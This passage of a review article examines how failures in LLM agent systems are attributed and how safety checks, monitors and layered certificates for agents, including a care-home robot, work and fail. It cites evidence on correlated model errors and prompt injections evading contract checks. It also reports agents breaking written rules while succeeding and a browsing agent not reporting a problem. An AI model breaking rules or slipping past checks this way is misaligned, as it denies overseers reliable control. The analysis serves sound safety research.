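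The word "knows" is probably too strong. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the prompted models did not have. It could have learned where in a transcript the labels usually fall, or what kind of step annotators tend to blame. A classifier trained only on each step's position would be a useful comparison. Zheng and colleagues also did not probe large models, which already score about as well when asked directly as the best probes of small models do.

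### Fuller execution records

A transcript of what each agent wrote can leave out what that agent was told. If the software connecting the agents had cut the word "July" from the planner's request, the reader's choice of column would have been reasonable, but the transcript would look the same. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such records.

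TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a coding agent called SWE-Agent. It records everything each agent received as well as what it produced, and describes how the system works. Chen and colleagues gave an attribution program based on GPT-4o different parts of this record, together with the correct answer to the task:

| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
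| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

A record of each step's inputs helps most in finding the step at which an agent went wrong. A developer can usually record them with little effort, but an outside investigator may have only the outputs.

Even with full records, early errors are hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 8% for errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until a later step fails.

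TraceElephant also lets a program rerun the system. The program selects up to three suspect steps, corrects each one and runs the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Because each rerun stops after three steps, it shows whether the agents' behaviour improved but not whether the run would have succeeded.

### How reliable the labels are

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and people do not always agree on the label. Before discussion, agreement among Chen and colleagues' three annotators was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78 on a similar scale for the decisive steps of coding agents. Barke and colleagues' figure of 0.89 seems to concern the type of failure rather than the step, and covers only 30 runs.

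Language models used as annotators also disagree. In *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies voted on the responsible step in 1,496 failed runs. They were unanimous on 766 (51%), and people had to review 384 that had no majority. Unanimous models can also share a mistake, as the coding agents in the N-version experiment did.

Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of them they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the team of agents had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own error. Five involved poor coordination. In one attempt, for example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of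 the uncertain ones. Doubtful labels may therefore explain part of its low overall score.

A labelling convention can also make a useless method look good. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents, which often fail by giving up before the task is done. No step in such a run makes success impossible, because the agent could have continued, so by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the transcript, matched the label 67 to 96% of the time.

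Naagarajan and Streif then replayed the agents' changes to the shop's or airline's database to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a change, and on those the last-step rule was barely better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based only on a step's position. By that measure, several published methods keep a clear advantage on other datasets, so reading the transcript helps.

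### Whether anyone reran the corrected run

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but the Who&When annotators judged this by reading. Some later projects test it. *AgenTracer* labels steps by replaying runs with corrections or by inserting a known fault. For *TrajAudit*, annotators wrote a correction for each labelled step and left the earlier steps unchanged. *TrajAudit* treats the result as evidence that the step was on a causal path to the failure, but not that it was the only cause.

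Ma and colleagues judge a diagnosis by whether acting on it repairs the run, rather than by attribution accuracy. Their program, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes an error in each, edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point and reruns the system from there. On tasks of the kind in Who&When, 18 to 28% of the failed runs then succeeded. They also found that several corrections could each repair the same run, which makes it hard to defend a single correct label.

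A failed repair is harder to interpret because the suspected step may not have caused the failure, or the edit may not have corrected that step. DoVer can change what the orchestrator tells the browsing agent, but it cannot give that agent a new skill such as searching within a page.

### When "would have succeeded" is a probability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a real defect or an unlucky sample. Similarly, if the agent succeeds after a correction, they may be unable to tell whether the correction worked or the new sample was lucky.

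Suppose a developer reruns a failed run many times from one suspicious step. With the original step left in place, 10% of the reruns succeed. With the step corrected, 60% do. The correction clearly helps, but it does not follow that it would have saved the run that failed. The chance that a run fails without the correction *and* succeeds with it is at least 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 and at most 0.6. Since 90% of uncorrected runs fail,

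$$\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 56\% \;\leq\; P(\text{correction would have saved it} \mid \text{it failed}) \;\leq\; \frac{0.6}{0.9} \approx 67\%$$

More reruns cannot narrow this range, because no single run happens both with and without the correction.

One rerun is weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. The agent still fails 40% of the time after the correction, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the step was not at fault. It also succeeds 10% of the time without any correction, so some of the runs that DoVer repaired might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. With five reruns of each version, there is still about a 6% chance that the corrected version succeeds no more often than the uncorrected one.

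Choosing the *earliest* decisive step is harder still. Suppose correcting an earlier step would raise success from 10% to 45%. The earlier step is the decisive error if "would have succeeded" means a success rate above 40%, but the later step is if it means a rate above 50%. Wang and colleagues' rule for failures that no single correction fully reverses would also select the later step, because correcting it reduces failure the most. A developer would need to rerun each correction roughly 90 times to distinguish 45% from 60% with reasonable confidence.

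Chen and colleagues' target has the opposite problem, because it requires that *no* continuation succeeds. Rerunning the system 20 times from a given step can't confirm this, since even if every rerun fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. In the email example, the sender might occasionally open the spreadsheet without being asked and notice the mistake. Failure would then not have been inevitable after step 4, and the definition, taken literally, would put the error at step 5, where the sender did what it was told.

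## Separate certificates for the layers of an agent

Because the faulty step is hard to find after an agent fails, developers might prefer to certify the agent's parts before anyone uses it. Bensalem and colleagues proposed a way to do this in May 2026. They count a run as safe if three guarantees hold: the plan follows the user's intent and the rules, the agent acts only in conditions it is approved for, and its movements are physically safe. Each guarantee has its own layer and certificate.

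### Three checks at three times

The proposal starts from when each kind of safety becomes checkable:

- Physical actions are often irreversible, so the agent has to check its plan against the user's intent and the rules before it acts.
- Whether conditions are acceptable depends on the state of the world, which the agent learns only from its sensors.
- Whether a movement is safe depends on the path and forces involved, which do not exist until the agent moves.

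Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an agent needs at least three separately certified layers, which they call user, operational and functional. They argue that a design with fewer layers must leave out a check, make it too early based on a guess, or hide all three inside one component.

The timing of the three checks is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that they need three certificates. One supplier could write a single program that makes all three checks at the right times, and one assessor could test it as a whole. Bensalem and colleagues would call that program a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, so no single-component design can count against their claim. Their more practical argument is that an assessor cannot measure how often each check works if the check's result is hidden.

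### A robot in a care home

The example is a robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods. A language model writes the robot's plan.

The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours without the caregiver's permission, or crosses a bathroom with the cameras on. It also sets limits on speed and force for the later layers.

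The operational layer uses the sensors to compare the surroundings with the robot's approved conditions. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the layer cancels that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, but the robot can still use it at reduced speed.

The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force while the robot hands over the water. In Room 18, furniture blocks the delivery point, so this layer sends an updated map back up so that the user layer can produce a new plan.

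Assume-guarantee contracts join the layers, so that each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The operational layer can assume that the plan includes only authorised rooms, and the functional layer can assume approved conditions and a speed limit.

Suppose the resident in Room 12 must not drink before an operation, and the only notice is a sign on her door. If the approved conditions don't mention such signs, the robot can bring her water while all three guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues define safety as all three guarantees holding, so premise 4 is true by definition and their calculation counts this run as safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a similar gap for agents that spend money. A payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees.

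### Calculating a rate for the whole robot

Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the proportions of runs in which the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues use 95%, 90% and 92% as illustrations. The Fréchet bound for these rates is

$$P(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 = 0.77$$

A weak layer limits the whole robot. If failing sensors lower the operational rate to 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% brings it back up to only 73%.

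Their preferred calculation is a chain of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU} = 0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the operational layer's rate in runs where the user guarantee held, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the functional layer's rate in runs where both earlier guarantees held. Of 1,000 requests, 950 meet the first guarantee, 893 of those also meet the second, and 857 of those also meet the third.

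The illustrative rates come from quite different systems. For example, the evidence for the operational layer includes a test of whether language models notice requests outside their assigned subject, from which we can infer little about how a system would behave in dim corridors.

To measure $p_{O|U}$, testers must run the operational layer on plans that the user layer has passed, excluding any bad plans it passed by mistake. Suppose the operational layer decides correctly on 98% of routine plans but only 60% of plans with last-minute changes. One user layer sends most changed plans back for clarification, so changed plans make up 5% of what it passes, and the operational layer's rate is 96.1%. A new user layer passes more changed plans, all within the rules, and they make up 20%. The rate falls to 90.4%, although the operational layer has not changed and the new user layer meets its own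 contract. The rate on the operational layer's certificate therefore depends on which user layer it was tested with.

### An error in the bound for pairs

Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that uses how often pairs of layers fail together. With $F_i$ for a failure of layer *i*, the main text has

$$P(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 + P(F_U \cap F_O) + P(F_U \cap F_F) + P(F_O \cap F_F)$$

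This is wrong if all three layers can fail together. Suppose each layer is safe in 90% of runs and all three always fail in the same runs. The first part of the formula gives 70%, and the three pairs add 10 points each, for a total of 100% instead of the correct 90%.

The exact probability that at least one layer fails is

$$P(\text{any fails}) = \sum_i P(F_i) - \sum_{i<j} P(F_i \cap F_j) + P(F_U \cap F_O \cap F_F)$$

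The published bound omits the last term, so it overstates safety by the probability that all three fail together. That probability cannot exceed the probability that any one pair fails together, so a valid bound adds only two of the three pair probabilities, preferably the two largest. In the example, this gives 70 + 10 + 10 = 90%, which is correct.

The appendix repeats the mistake. With each pair of layers failing together in 2% of runs and all three in 0.4%, it reports a lower bound of 83.0%, which is above its exact value of 82.6%. The valid lower bound is 81.0%. The appendix also gives 85.7% as the exact value, calculated from the chain of conditional probabilities. The two exact values differ because their inputs conflict. For $p_{O|U}$ to be 94%, the user and operational layers would have to fail together in 4.3% of runs, not the 2% given above.

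Even correct data on how often pairs of stages succeed together can leave a wide range for how often all the stages do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example of three stages that each succeed 60% of the time, with every pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. All three could then succeed together between 33.0% and 46.5% of the time. The two-pair bound gives exactly 33.0%, while the published bound gives about 60%, which is impossible because all three stages cannot succeed together more often than any pair does.

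Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring the success rates of larger groups of stages. Their program searches every pattern of joint failures that fits the measurements and reports the lowest success rate among them. For one four-stage pipeline, the guaranteed rate was 24.6% using measurements of single stages and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were also included.

### When one layer has to catch another's mistakes

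If the same language model underlies several layers, one weakness in it can make them all fail. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the bounds remain valid in this case but may be too cautious. This is true of a chain that needs every layer to succeed, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than the same number of failures spread across different runs.

Multiplying separately measured rates is wrong where one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as in the user layer. There, a language model writes the plan and a checker looks for violations, so a plan that breaks a rule gets through only if the checker misses it. Suppose 10% of plans break a rule, and the checker missed 10% of violations in its own tests. Multiplying these rates suggests that 1% of plans are bad and get through, so the developer might certify the layer at 99%. But if the checker runs on the same model and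 misses 60% of the violations that this model makes, 6% get through and the true figure is 94%. A developer can avoid this error by testing the planner and checker together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail together on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. The handoff may explain some of this, since the second agent works from what the first sends. But giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from another company made no further significant difference.

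### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a group of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In a group of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

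This kind of agreement matters for a checker, because any different answer would at least raise an alarm. It does not show how often two models are both wrong, and models that have little in common can still choose the same plausible wrong option. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Two newer papers count how often every model in a group is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Each was wrong on 28 to 36% of items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000, when independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

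$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" are on sentences that people also disagree about. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so they understated the joint failures. Seventeen problems is a small count, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

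Voting therefore helps less than you would expect from the number of models. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models whose writing differed most in structure. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

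The evidence on using a checker from another company is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when it checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or from others in their family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar preference on questions about medical images, even when the checker did not know which model had written the answer.

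Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found almost no benefit from mixing model families. They gave pairs of models the same true and false statements and read each model's judgement from its internal activations. The correlation between errors was 0.26 across families and 0.36 within them. But pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and a second way of reading the activations gave a slightly higher rate for different families. Using another family may mainly help by preventing a model from favouring its own reasoning, which this experiment could not test because the models judged fixed statements instead of each other's answers.

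Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The method misses shared errors where both models accept only the false statement.

### Certificates after a model update

Bensalem and colleagues accept that a new language model invalidates the measured rates, though the contracts can keep the same wording. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise limit a certificate to the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested.

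To measure a layer again and be 95% confident that it keeps its guarantee in 99.9% of runs, a developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a violation. If the update changes which plans the user layer passes, the developer also has to measure the operational and functional rates again. Separate certification then saves much less work.

A rule that ordinary software enforces on every action holds up much better after an update than a measured rate does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents such rules, in the form of contracts, for agents that use software tools. One contract allows a refund only after approval and only up to $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, a program blocks the call before it runs, without using a language model. Each contract separates what the agent must do from what its surroundings must supply,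 such as valid authorisation, so a violation report also indicates whether the agent or its surroundings failed.

On customer-service tasks, the contracts raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled safely from 32% to 98%. The agent completed 90% of permitted tasks with the contracts and 91% without them. Putting the rules in the model's instructions instead achieved 94% safety with the original model but 45% with a weaker one, while the contracts achieved 98% with both.

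These contracts cover only what a program can check in the agent's messages and tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues tested them against malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. A care home could enforce the robot's speed limit this way, but not the requirement to notice that a resident is unwell. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as only a first step towards combining contracts, so it does not give a safety rate for a whole agent.

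### Dependent steps and drift

The rates are hard to estimate even if the model never changes. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so 200 steps are not 200 independent tests. If the robot misreads the rest hours at the start, it may break the same rule in every room. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but none yet covers runs of different lengths that pass through several layers.

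Uncertainty also grows when developers multiply the rates. If each of the three rates in the chain could be wrong by two percentage points either way, their product could be anywhere from 80% to 91%.

Conditions also drift after certification, for example when a care home changes its furniture or routines. Under an ordinary contract, a layer's guarantee no longer applies once its assumption fails, however slightly. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation. This can work for speeds and distances, but nobody has a good measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. "Bring water if needed" and "bring water if asked" differ by one word, but a resident with dementia may need water and never ask for it.

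The proposal also covers only one agent at a time. The user layer checks that a person authorised the request, but provides no guarantee about messages from other agents. Those messages could mislead the robot without containing a forbidden instruction.

### Testing the whole agent

Some researchers would train an agent to be safe instead of dividing it into layers. Bensalem and colleagues think training complements contracts but doubt that it can replace them, because certification needs explicit guarantees. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where possible, but consider probabilistic ones unavoidable for a system with a language model and imperfect sensors. Running three checks takes time, so they limit the proposal to agents that plan more slowly than the checks run.

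They also concede that a layer could be perfectly safe by blocking everything. Xiao and colleagues found something close to this when a second language model checked every tool call. Safety reached 98%, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks.

A harder objection is that the chain of conditional probabilities may add nothing to an end-to-end test. To measure the functional layer's rate, testers need runs in which the first two guarantees held. If they get them by running the complete robot on 1,000 requests, then

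$$\frac{950}{1000} \times \frac{893}{950} \times \frac{857}{893} = \frac{857}{1000}$$

They could have counted the 857 safe runs directly. The separate rates still show where the other 143 went wrong, which helps with repairs. Separate testing also saves work if testers can collect approved plans once and reuse them to test the functional layer in thousands of simulated corridors, at least until the plans change. When a developer can run the complete system, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend measuring its success rate directly, because that requires no assumption about how the failures overlap.

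Huo and colleagues consider end-to-end tests especially important for agents, because a correct result often depends on how tools, memory and outside services work together. These tests need a realistic environment and a way to check side effects, such as changes to a database. Developers also have no accepted measure of when they have tested enough.

A test that checks only the final result can miss violations along the way. In one set of customer-service tasks, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7, now an old model, got the right result on all four attempts for 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the type of service. It completed no task four times without breaking a written rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. That violation is fairly harmless, but a score based on results would also miss a refund issued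 before approval. For the care robot, testers would need to record whether it entered a room during rest hours as well as whether it delivered the water. They could also put a "do not drink" sign on one of the doors.
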